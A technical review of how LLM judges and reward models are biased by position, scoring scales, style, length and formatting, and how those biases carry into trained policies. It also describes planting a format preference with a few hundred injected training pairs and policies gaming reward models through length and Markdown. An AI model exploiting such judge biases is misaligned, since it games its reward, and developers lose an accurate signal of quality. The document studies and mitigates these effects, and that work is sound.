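A judge that always picked the first position would give every response a reward of ½, so the policy wouldn't learn anything from it, right or wrong.

For direct preference optimization, Xu, Liu and colleagues instead kept only the pairs in which the same response won in both orders. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, this rule would discard 56% of the pairs. Most of those would be close calls, because a position bonus can overturn only a weak preference. The rule would still keep pairs in which one response wins by a wide margin on style alone.

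### Position bias in a scoring scale

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that even when a judge scores a response alone, position bias can enter through the scoring scale. The judge's prompt often describes what each score means, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", and the judge has to pick one. This is in effect a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour certain positions in a list of options.

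This position bias is hard to see in an ordinary prompt. A judge that often answers 5 may be rating the responses as good or may be favouring the last option. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues separated the two explanations with balanced permutation, in which the judge scores the same response ten times. Five prompts use the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 (2-3-4-5-1, and so on), and the other five use the rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so every score appears in every position exactly twice. A judge that always gives a certain response a 4 will pick each position twice, so an unbiased judge picks each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the responses are.

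On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the summary in the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often than the last, at 28% and 17%. GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased of the six judges, picked each close to 20% of the time.

The team also ranked four responses to each prompt, once by their scores with the usual option order and once by their average scores over the ten orders. The top response differed between the two rankings for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data. For GPT-OSS-120B, the range was 21% to 38%.

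GPT-OSS-120B barely favours any position overall, so such a lean can't be the main cause of the changes. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues point out that the order can still affect individual responses in different directions. Some of the changes may also come from ties. A judge that reads the same prompt repeatedly mostly gives the same whole number, so two good responses can easily both get a 4, while averaging over ten orders separates them. A developer who picks the best response would still get a different one, but this is less worrying than the judge reversing a clear preference.

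Random orders worked about as well as ten carefully balanced prompts. Averaging over three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings, and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. The improvement was mostly in strongly biased judges. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the average bias almost unchanged, but adding two worked reference points reduced it by about a third.

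When a judge scored all of a rubric's criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. At most, a criterion's average score differed by 0.8 points on a five-point scale depending on its place in the list. Randomising the score options doesn't fix this, so the criteria need shuffling too.

Reward models that score each response alone can also have position bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in strong reward models when the text contained a list of possible answers. This bias depends on where an answer appears in the list, so swapping two responses in a judge's prompt wouldn't reveal it.

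### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A developer can get a preference by asking a judge to compare two responses, or by having it score each one alone and choosing the one with the higher score. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of inconsistency: the two methods often disagree, and comparisons can contradict one another.

Score-comparison inconsistency occurs when a judge scores one response higher than another but that response loses or ties the comparison, or when both get the same score but one wins the comparison. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which this happens.

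Pairwise transitivity inconsistency occurs when A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. Wang and colleagues measure the share of sets of four or five responses that contain such a contradiction. A set of five contains ten trios, and one contradictory trio is enough to count the whole set, so these rates are much higher than the rate per trio.

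| Judge | Conflict ratio, usual method → TrustJudge | Sets of five with a contradiction, usual method → TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

Some of these conflicts come from the coarse scale. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, two fairly good responses will often both get a 4, and any preference between them then counts as a conflict.

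Many of the contradictions between comparisons come from position bias. In the usual method, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and Wang and colleagues record a tie if the verdicts differ. Suppose the judge favours A over B by 1.5 in log-odds and B over C by another 1.5, and being shown first adds 2. The position bonus is larger than each preference, so A ties with B and B ties with C. But the judge favours A over C by 3, so A wins in both orders. These results count as a contradiction, although the underlying preferences are consistent.

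TrustJudge changes both methods. For single scores, the judge uses a scale of 100 points, and its score is a probability-weighted average, as in direct RLAIF. For comparisons, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of each outcome from the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total:

total for A = P(A wins | A first) + P(A wins | A second)

It does the same for B and for a tie. This is essentially Lee and colleagues' averaging with a third option. If the judge in the earlier example gave ties no probability, A would win with a total of 1.22 to B's 0.78, whereas the usual method would record a tie.

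The rates are lower partly because there are fewer ties. Equal scores and order-dependent verdicts no longer create conflicts automatically. Accuracy also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o's comparisons and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B's. But a tie counts as wrong when the correct verdict is that A is better, so breaking ties gives the judge more chances to be right. Perhaps more important, GPT-4o's scores and comparisons still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs with TrustJudge.

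A judge trained to reason isn't necessarily more consistent. With the usual method, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a conflict ratio of 58.8%, twice that of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that training focused on maths damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge.

Wang and colleagues also tested the finer scores as training labels. They trained two small models with direct preference optimization, using preferences derived from either the usual five-point scores or the TrustJudge scores. With TrustJudge labels, the win rate on a standard chatbot test was 3.2 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for response length reduced these gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points, so longer responses seem to explain about half of the improvement.

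A standard reward model gives each response one number, so if it is trained on contradictory labels such as A over B, B over C and C over A, its scores can't match all of them. Scoring each response alone always produces a consistent ranking, but the ranking may still be wrong.

### Biases that grow in a direct comparison

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features sway a judge more easily when it scores responses alone or in pairs. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench and recorded which one a judge preferred. A language model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts. The judge rated the pair again.

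The rewritten response moved ahead of the other response in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two directly, but in only 9% when the judge scored each alone from 1 to 7. All three styles had about the same effect, and the rates were similar for four judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders for every comparison, so averaging over order did not remove this bias.

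The 9% is partly a result of the coarse scale. In another test, where all the responses followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of pairs but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A style that slightly affects a judge's assessment can decide the winner of a comparison without changing a whole-number score.

But low sensitivity isn't the whole explanation, because the distraction also hurt comparisons when one response really was better. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a response that followed all the formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. When they made the faulty response more assertive, the judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. The judges' separate scores identified the better response about as well as before.

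Adding more responses to the prompt doesn't solve the problem. When Llama-3-70B ranked three responses at once, replacing one reversed its preference between the other two in 7% of cases if the replaced response came last, and in 13.5% if it came first. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 10.5% and 17%. Random variation could account for some of these reversals, but the difference between the two positions suggests that order matters here too.

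Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that judges favour long and authoritative-sounding responses more strongly when comparing responses directly. However, scoring alone isn't always better, because a judge that can't see the other response may miss small but real differences. Their method, PREPAIR, has the judge reason about each response separately before comparing them. This reduced the bias and improved accuracy on LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges, and it also outperformed separate scoring on MT-Bench. Developers may therefore be able to keep direct comparison and change only how the judge prepares for it.

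## Lists, bold text and emojis, from the label to the trained model

Most of the experiments so far measure only a verdict or a score. For styling, researchers have also measured how much raters favour bold text and lists, planted that preference in a reward model's training data, and counted how often the resulting policies used bold text and lists. Nobody seems to have done all of this for a role or a quotation, so styling is the closest measured precedent for how presentation could affect a trained model.

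According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), many reward models are well known to favor long or richly formatted responses, emojis and lists. The paper tries to reduce such biases by reweighting the training data.

### What people, GPT-4 and reward models prefer

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) first checked which formats were more common in the preferred responses of four existing collections of comparisons. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the preferred responses were longer and had more bold text, lists, exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure". GPT-4's labels favoured the same features, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The responses people preferred were on average 20% longer than the ones they rejected, compared with 36% in one of the collections GPT-4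 labelled.

These counts can't separate the effect of format from that of content, because a stronger model may write better answers and also use more bold text. Zhang and colleagues therefore took responses that contained a format and removed only the format. This gave them 200 pairs per format, with the same content in both responses of each pair. The table shows how often each rater preferred the formatted version, with a tie counted as half.

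| Rater | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5% | 71% or 76% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B (pairwise) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| Pairwise-model-8B (pairwise) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All six favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. GPT-4's list figure is uncertain because the paper's summary gives 76% but its detailed counts come to 71%. In those counts, GPT-4 called 53% of the list pairs a tie. The last three models in the table score each response separately and almost never tie, so a tiny difference counts as a full win. ArmoRM's 98% shows a consistent preference for bold text, but not necessarily a large one.

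OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, though not format bias. It favors bold text less than FsfairX does, but it favors lists more.

Zhang and colleagues also print two cases in which GPT-4 ranked response B above response A, but ranked A above B once A had bold text or lists. In one case, both responses correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow.

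### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

To see how such a preference gets into a reward model, Zhang and colleagues first built training data without it. They formed 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored, so that one response in each pair scored clearly higher. They then deleted the samples that contained the formats under study.

Next they added a small number of biased pairs, in which a response with bold text or a list was labelled as preferred over the same response without it. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on the 200 matched pairs for that format.

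| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. In that case, about 100 pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points.

So few pairs are probably enough because the two responses in each pair have the same content, so the reward model can fit the label only by giving the format a higher score. The rest of the data contained no examples in which a formatted response lost, because the team had deleted them. Real preference data has such examples, so 500 biased pairs might have less effect there.

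However, ordinary data can produce an even stronger preference than injected data. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the same kind of data without deleting the formatted responses, it preferred bold text in 89% of the matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. The injection experiment is therefore better evidence of how little data a bias needs than of where reward models' biases usually come from.

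### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to select responses and to train policies. The simplest method, best-of-n, has a language model write n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With a reward model that had both biases (0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs), increasing n raised the share of chosen responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

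Three training methods started from the same version of Llama-3-8B, which rarely used bold text, and used the same reward model. In offline DPO, the reward model ranked five responses by the starting model to each of 60,000 prompts, and the policy learned from the best and worst of each five. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and in each round the reward model ranked responses by the latest policy. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also trains on the policy's latest responses.

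| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Another team's iterative DPO, different reward model | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Another team's PPO, different reward model | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Models trained with methods that kept collecting new responses used bold text far more than models trained with offline DPO, probably because offline DPO had very few bold responses to learn from. If the starting model uses bold text in 0.4% of its responses, only about 2% of prompts will have a bold response among the five. With the other methods, the first round makes bold text more common, so the second round has many more bold responses to reward.

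The last two rows limit what we can conclude about the injected pairs. Those policies started from the same model, but their reward models had no injected bias, and one of them still ended up with more bold text than any of the policies trained by Zhang and colleagues. The table also has no run with the team's own uninjected reward model. In a separate offline DPO test with a starting model that already used a lot of formatting, even the uninjected reward model increased both formats, although the injected ones generally increased their own format more. The results therefore show that training increases the use of these formats, but not how much of the increase comes from the injected pairs. Reward models with less than 1% biased pairs were tested only on matched pairs, while those used to train policies had 1.4% to 2.1%.

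### Two reward models from human preferences

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from human annotators and trained several reward models on different parts of them, without deliberately introducing a bias. They trained the English reward model on general, scientific and coding tasks, and the multilingual one on conversations in 13 other languages. Both models are based on Llama-3.3-70B.

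The team used RM-Bench to measure how style affected the English and multilingual models. This test has a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each in three versions: short, long, and long with Markdown (simple symbols that mark headings, bold text and lists). When both answers were short, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the correct answer was short and the incorrect one long, accuracy was only 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual one. When both answers were long, adding Markdown to the incorrect one lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for the English model and 4.0 for the multilingual one.

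Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.3-70B with each of these reward models and with an earlier one of theirs. These are the averages per response on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts:

| | Before training | English reward model | Multilingual reward model | Earlier reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 | 3,558 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
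| Bold markers | 5.5 | 20.1 | 4.8 | 12.2 |
| List items | 10.2 | 23.7 | 8.4 | 15.7 |

The policies differ in the direction that the reward models' preferences suggest. The English reward model rewarded length much more, and its policy produced 3.4 times as much text as before. Much of the added Markdown came with the extra text. Bold markers increased by a factor of 3.7, barely more than length, and list items by only 2.3. Headings increased by a factor of 15, far more than the text did.

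In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a folk tune in a text-based music notation. The policy trained with the English reward model explains the notation, writes the tune, goes through it symbol by symbol, recommends software and adds tips for composing. The policy trained with the multilingual reward model writes the tune and two short paragraphs.

A modest preference for length in the labels became a much larger change in the policy. In the English data, the preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones, depending on the subject, but the policy's responses became 238% longer. Format counts in the labels are also a poor predictor of which formats the policy will use more. In the multilingual data, the preferred responses had 77% more bold markers than the rejected ones, a wider gap than in any of the English data, yet the multilingual policy used slightly fewer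 bold markers than before.

A reward model's sensitivity to style doesn't reliably predict the size of the change either. The earlier reward model was right on 92% of RM-Bench pairs when style favoured the correct answer and on 48% when it favoured the incorrect one. This 44-point gap is about twice the English model's 21, but responses from the policy trained with the earlier model grew only 18% longer. The amount of training may be part of the reason. The English run lasted 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual run and 100 for the earlier model, although its learning rate was lower. The runs also used different prompts, so the differences in the table can't all be attributed to the reward model.

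### People's own preference for structure

If people like lists and bold text, a reward model that favours such formatting may have learned what it was supposed to learn. Tests with matched content show that format alone can decide a comparison, but not that the decision is wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat a preference of 50% as ideal, which would be right only if readers got nothing from the format. But a numbered list can help readers, for example by making five countries easier to count than they would be in a sentence.

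*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of people and reward models on closely matched pairs of responses. A language model rewrote a response to add a feature, such as a list, and then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models chose the structured version about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority of people on only about 13% of the pairs. On jargon and vague claims, they disagreed with people more than half the time.

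Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. This brought the models closer to people on jargon and vagueness, but raised their disagreement with people on structure from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models already favored structure about as much as people did, so reducing that preference made them worse at predicting people's choices.

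The objection is therefore a good one for lists when two answers are otherwise equally good, but it is much weaker when one answer is wrong, since readers who like lists don't want a wrong answer just because it has one. On RM-Bench, the reward model Tulu-3-8B chose the correct answer 92% of the time when it had the better formatting, but only 34% of the time when the incorrect answer did.

A preference for length is also harder to defend than a preference for structure. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with people's on the same conversations. Both tended to prefer the longer answer. But when people preferred the shorter one, GPT-4 agreed with them much less often, because it still tended to choose the longer one.

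A policy can overuse formatting even when it is trained on a preference that people share. The people in these tests compared an answer that had a list with one that didn't, so their choices are weak evidence about whether they want nine headings in every reply. Wang and colleagues note that their annotators saw rendered Markdown, with real bold text and headings. The annotators' preference may not apply on a screen that shows the raw symbols, where the same response is full of asterisks.

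### Removing the preference from a reward model

To remove the preference for bold text and lists, Zhang and colleagues deleted every response that used them from the training data, and lost 57% of their pairs. The preference for both formats fell to about 50%, but accuracy on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench fell from 71% to 64%. They got better results with a reward model that splits its score into a quality part and a format part, with a training penalty for any correlation between the quality part and the amount of formatting. This also brought both preferences close to 50%, and Chat Hard accuracy was 73%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reached a similar balance with another change to the training.

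Several methods from 2026 leave the trained reward model mostly unchanged and intervene when it scores a response. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of responses with and without Markdown to find ten internal features that react to it, and set those features to zero. Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points when formatting favoured the incorrect answer, and fell by 5.1 points when it favoured the correct one. The drop is expected because the reward models lost a cue that had helped them identify the correct answer.

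The features do not transfer safely between reward models. When Sun and colleagues used the ten features from a Skywork model in Tulu-3-8B, its accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on pairs where formatting misleads, but fell from 92% to 54% on pairs where formatting helps.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity goes up or down with length, paragraph breaks, words copied from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. Their method holds these neurons at their median values while the reward model scores a response, so their activity no longer varies with the response. It changes less than 2% of the neurons and does not cover lists.

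Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changed only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies its internal state h by a set of weights w to get the score. They estimated the direction c in which h moves when a response becomes, say, longer, and removed some of the weight that lies in that direction:

new w = w − λ · (w·c / c·c) · c

Suppose h consists of two numbers, the weights w are (3, 4), and length affects only the second number. With λ = 1, the weights become (3, 0), and length no longer affects the score. With λ = ½, they become (3, 2). The team picked λ separately for each feature, limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on ordinary preference pairs. For each new dataset, the method also selects which features to correct, without labels showing which responses are better.

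The version that combines several corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on a test of judging biases, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Chatbot Arena votes that conflict with style. The last gain is the largest, but 50.8% is about what guessing would achieve. All three tests focus on bias, so they reveal little about how much accuracy the method loses when style is a useful clue.

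Both teams also trained policies with the treated reward models, which matters more here than benchmark accuracy.

| Remedy and policy | Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Treated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neurons in GRM-2B, Gemma-2-9B | Bold markers | 14.8 | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| Fixed neurons in GRM-2B, Gemma-2-9B | Characters | 1,323 | 1,538 | 1,511 |
| Fixed neurons in FsfairX, Gemma-2-9B | Bold markers | 14.8 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
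| BiasReducer in Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B | Words | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| BiasReducer in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | Words | 301 | 318 | 291 |

Fixing the neurons prevented only about a sixth of the increase in bold markers with GRM and less than a tenth with FsfairX. It had hardly changed the labels. Among pairs whose responses differed in the amount of bold text, GRM preferred the one with more 65.3% of the time before the intervention and 65.0% after. For FsfairX, this share rose slightly.

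Shinoda and colleagues reduced bold text more with a much cruder method, subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character in a response. The Gemma policy trained this way with GRM used 18.3 bold markers per response, presumably because shorter responses have less room for them. But its responses also became shorter than before training, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 57% to 50%. With the fixed neurons, the win rate stayed at 57%.

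BiasReducer prevented about four-fifths of the increase in length for Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing less than before training. Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge, rated the quality of Qwen's responses slightly higher than when Qwen was trained with the original reward model, and Llama's about the same. This is the most encouraging result of the group, but both policies used the same reward model, which had improved the most of the five reward models on two of the three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report the length, verbosity and flattery of the policies' responses, but not their use of bold text or lists.

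### What a policy can add and what it cannot choose

The policy sometimes writes bold text, and training makes it more common because responses with bold text score higher. The developer's code sets the role marker, the speaker's name and the response's position in a comparison, so the policy can't learn to produce them.

The figures for bold text therefore don't predict how far a presentation effect would spread. That depends on whether the presentation helps some responses more than others, as it does when a judge overlooks errors in a response shown as its own turn.

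The boundary is somewhat blurred because a policy can imitate some kinds of presentation in its own text. For example, if raters rewarded answers that begin with "Experts agree that", the policy could learn to use that phrase, just as it can learn to use bold text.

Bold text is also unusually easy to notice, because a developer can count asterisks before and after training. If a judge that was too lenient has made a policy slightly less accurate, the developer would have to check whether the policy's answers are correct to find the problem.

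## Which label shifts survive training

A policy can't choose how a judge sees its responses, so presentation can affect the policy only through the labels. The effect depends on which responses benefit. A presentation might give every response the same bonus, add random errors, or favour responses that have a certain trait or come from a certain model.

We used the standard formulas, not experiments, to work out what training does to each of these shifts. Real training only approximates these formulas.

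### The same bonus for every response

Suppose a rater scores every response a fixed number of points higher in one presentation than in another. This bonus cancels in a Bradley–Terry comparison, which depends only on the difference between two scores. It also cancels in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that response:

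advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In GRPO, rewards of 2, 4 and 6 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding 3 to each reward raises the average by 3 and leaves the spread unchanged, so the advantages stay the same. Halving all three rewards doesn't change them either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A presentation that shrinks every gap by the same factor would weaken soft labels, but GRPO would undo the shrinkage. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, as Lambert explains, so the size of the gaps still affects their advantages.

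This result can fail when the scale has a maximum. If a judge rates responses from 1 to 10 and a presentation adds 2 points to each rating, responses that deserved 8, 9 and 10 all get a 10, so training on these ratings can't teach a model which is better.

The bonus also has to be the same for all the responses that compete with each other. In rejection sampling, a developer has the policy write several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and fine-tunes the policy on the best. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Picking the five highest scores overall leaves out the fifth prompt, whose best response scores only 0.6. If a presentation added 0.3 to that prompt's scores alone, two of its responses would replace two others in the top five. Picking the best response to each prompt would select the same five responses with or without the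 bonus.

### Pass marks

An equal bonus does matter when a developer keeps every response that scores above a fixed threshold. Suppose a judge grades 100 true answers and 100 false ones, and accepts 60 of the true and 20 of the false. A quarter of the accepted answers are false. If a different presentation raises both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points, the judge accepts 75 true answers and 35 false ones, and the false share rises to 32%.

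Rabbani and colleagues measured real judges' acceptance rates in *DialDefer*, so we can do the same calculation with those rates. The second column shows what a filter based on these verdicts would let through.

| Judge | False share of accepted answers, statement → speaker | True answers accepted minus false answers accepted, statement → speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.0% → 42.3% | 20.7 → 18.5 points |
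| Gemma-3-12B | 37.2% → 41.0% | 24.8 → 22.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.4% → 34.6% | 27.2 → 25.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 30.4% → 32.2% | 39.3 → 35.2 points |

The last column matters more if the developer uses the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average reward is then higher for true answers than for false ones by exactly the gap in that column. In the example with 200 answers, the gap is 40 points in both presentations, so the average push towards true answers is the same even though the filtered data got worse.

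*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a theoretical model by Rad and colleagues in which wrong answers spread during training if this gap is negative and die out if it is positive. The paper tested this prediction with a test suite that let some faulty programs pass but still separated right from wrong on average. Wrong answers didn't spread in any of the three families tested, but in two families their share stayed flat instead of shrinking. The average also doesn't show that close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, mainly on tasks that could be identified in advance.

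Two checkers with similar gaps can produce very different filtered data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, reports that a language model checking maths solutions had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If the language model's figures are also rates among incorrect and correct solutions, the gaps are 50 points for the language model and 59 for AceMath-7B-RM. In an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions, 29% of those accepted by the language model would then be wrong, compared with 3% for AceMath-7B-RM. The figures come from different test sets, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are a poor basis for ranking the checkers.

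Extreme leniency can harm reinforcement learning too. When every response in a group passes, all the advantages are zero and the prompt gives GRPO no learning signal. If verdicts were independent, all eight responses in a group would pass less than 2% of the time with a judge that accepts 60% of responses, and 43% of the time with one that accepts 90%.

### Random errors

The largest judge that Lee and colleagues tested chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. Suppose position alone decides that share of the labels, and the developer shows each pair once in a random order. Then

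observed preference rate = 0.82 × true preference rate + 0.18 × 0.5

A true rate of 0.80 appears as about 0.75. The better response still wins more often, and would as long as position determines less than 100% of the labels.

But the reward model learns smaller score differences. When a preference rate of 0.80 appears as 0.75, the Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 1.39 points to about 1.1. Clear preferences lose the most, since a rate of 0.99 appears as 0.90, which cuts the gap from 4.6 points to 2.2.

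*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) measured how random errors in correctness checks affect trained policies. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and deliberately corrupted some of the checks. With clean checks, the policy averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. The average fell to 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of the correct answers, and to 46.8% when it accepted 10% of the wrong ones.

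Passing wrong answers may have done more harm because a policy that is right less than half the time writes more wrong answers than right ones. The way GRPO calculates advantages could also contribute. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the checker passes one, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

These errors were independent of one another, but judges' errors often are not. *Checking the Checkers* found that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that together the judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Adding more judges would therefore remove much less error than adding the same number of independent ones.

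### A bonus for a trait

The way responses are presented could plausibly make a judge favour confident-sounding ones, since Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive rewrite helped a losing response much more in direct comparisons than in separate scores. Such a bonus would not cancel out between competing responses, because they differ in how confident they sound.

The strength of the effect depends on how far the developer lets the policy move from its starting point, the reference model. A common training objective is

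average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's response probabilities differ from those of the reference model, and β sets the penalty for that difference. Lambert derives the policy that maximises this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. That divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the best policy. Adding the same bonus to every response's reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the bonus also cancels here.

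A bonus of 0.2 for confident responses doesn't cancel. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a confident response by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The table shows the resulting share of confident responses if they would otherwise earn the same rewards as tentative ones.

| Confident responses before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
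| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The policy can become more accurate at the same time. Suppose half of its responses are correct, half sound confident, and the two traits are unrelated. Being correct adds 0.1 to the reward and sounding confident adds 0.2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is correct 73% of the time, but 88% of its mistakes sound confident. Both figures were 50% before training. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the second change.

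Experiments on other biases support the view that training amplifies traits the reward model or judge favours. The policies in *From Lists to Emojis* used more bold text and lists after training with reward models that favoured them. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies with three different judges on the same prompts and criteria. The policies were similar in quality, but one judge, a Claude Sonnet model, rewarded longer responses, and more of its policy's outputs ran into the length limit. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study of a policy trained on a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward vanished, so that part of the gain had depended on wording.

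*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that a checker with a low error rate can still harm training if its errors favour one kind of answer. In one test, the checker wrongly accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number, on either side. The researchers then halved the accepted range and placed it entirely above or entirely below the correct number. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage to the trained models, apparently because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

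### A bonus for one source of responses

Preference data often mix responses from several models. Lambert describes collections that combine the policy's own responses with those of other models. Some collections take every preferred response from a large Qwen model and every rejected one from a small one.

Suppose a developer shows the policy's own responses to the judge in an assistant turn and other models' responses as quotations in a user message. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated the same work more favourably in an assistant turn, so the policy's responses may get a bonus b that the others don't:

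P(own response preferred) = σ(r(own) − r(other) + b)

If both responses are equally good and the bonus b is 1, the policy's response wins 73% of the time instead of 50%. Swapping the order doesn't help, because the policy's response gets the bonus in either position.

Training then favours whatever distinguishes the policy's text from the other models' text, such as its usual openings or length. The policy may keep or exaggerate habits that a fair comparison would have removed. Showing all the responses in the same way fixes this.

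This problem mostly disappears when the policy wrote all the competing responses, as in GRPO, but a pairwise judge can bring it back. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two ways of turning comparisons into rewards. In the exhaustive version, each of n responses takes part in 2(n − 1) comparisons, or 14 for a group of eight. In the version with fewer comparisons, the judge compares every response with a single pivot response, and the pivot's reward is its average over all those comparisons.

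If a template always put the pivot first and the judge favoured the first position, only the pivot would get the bonus. If the pivot were chosen at random, the bonus would be another random error. If the software always chose the longest response as the pivot, for example, the bonus would become a reward for length.

### What a reward model can inherit

A reward model trained on AI labels receives only the prompt and the response, not the judge's instructions, the speaker's name or the order of the two responses. It can therefore learn a presentation effect only if something in the prompt or the response predicts the effect.

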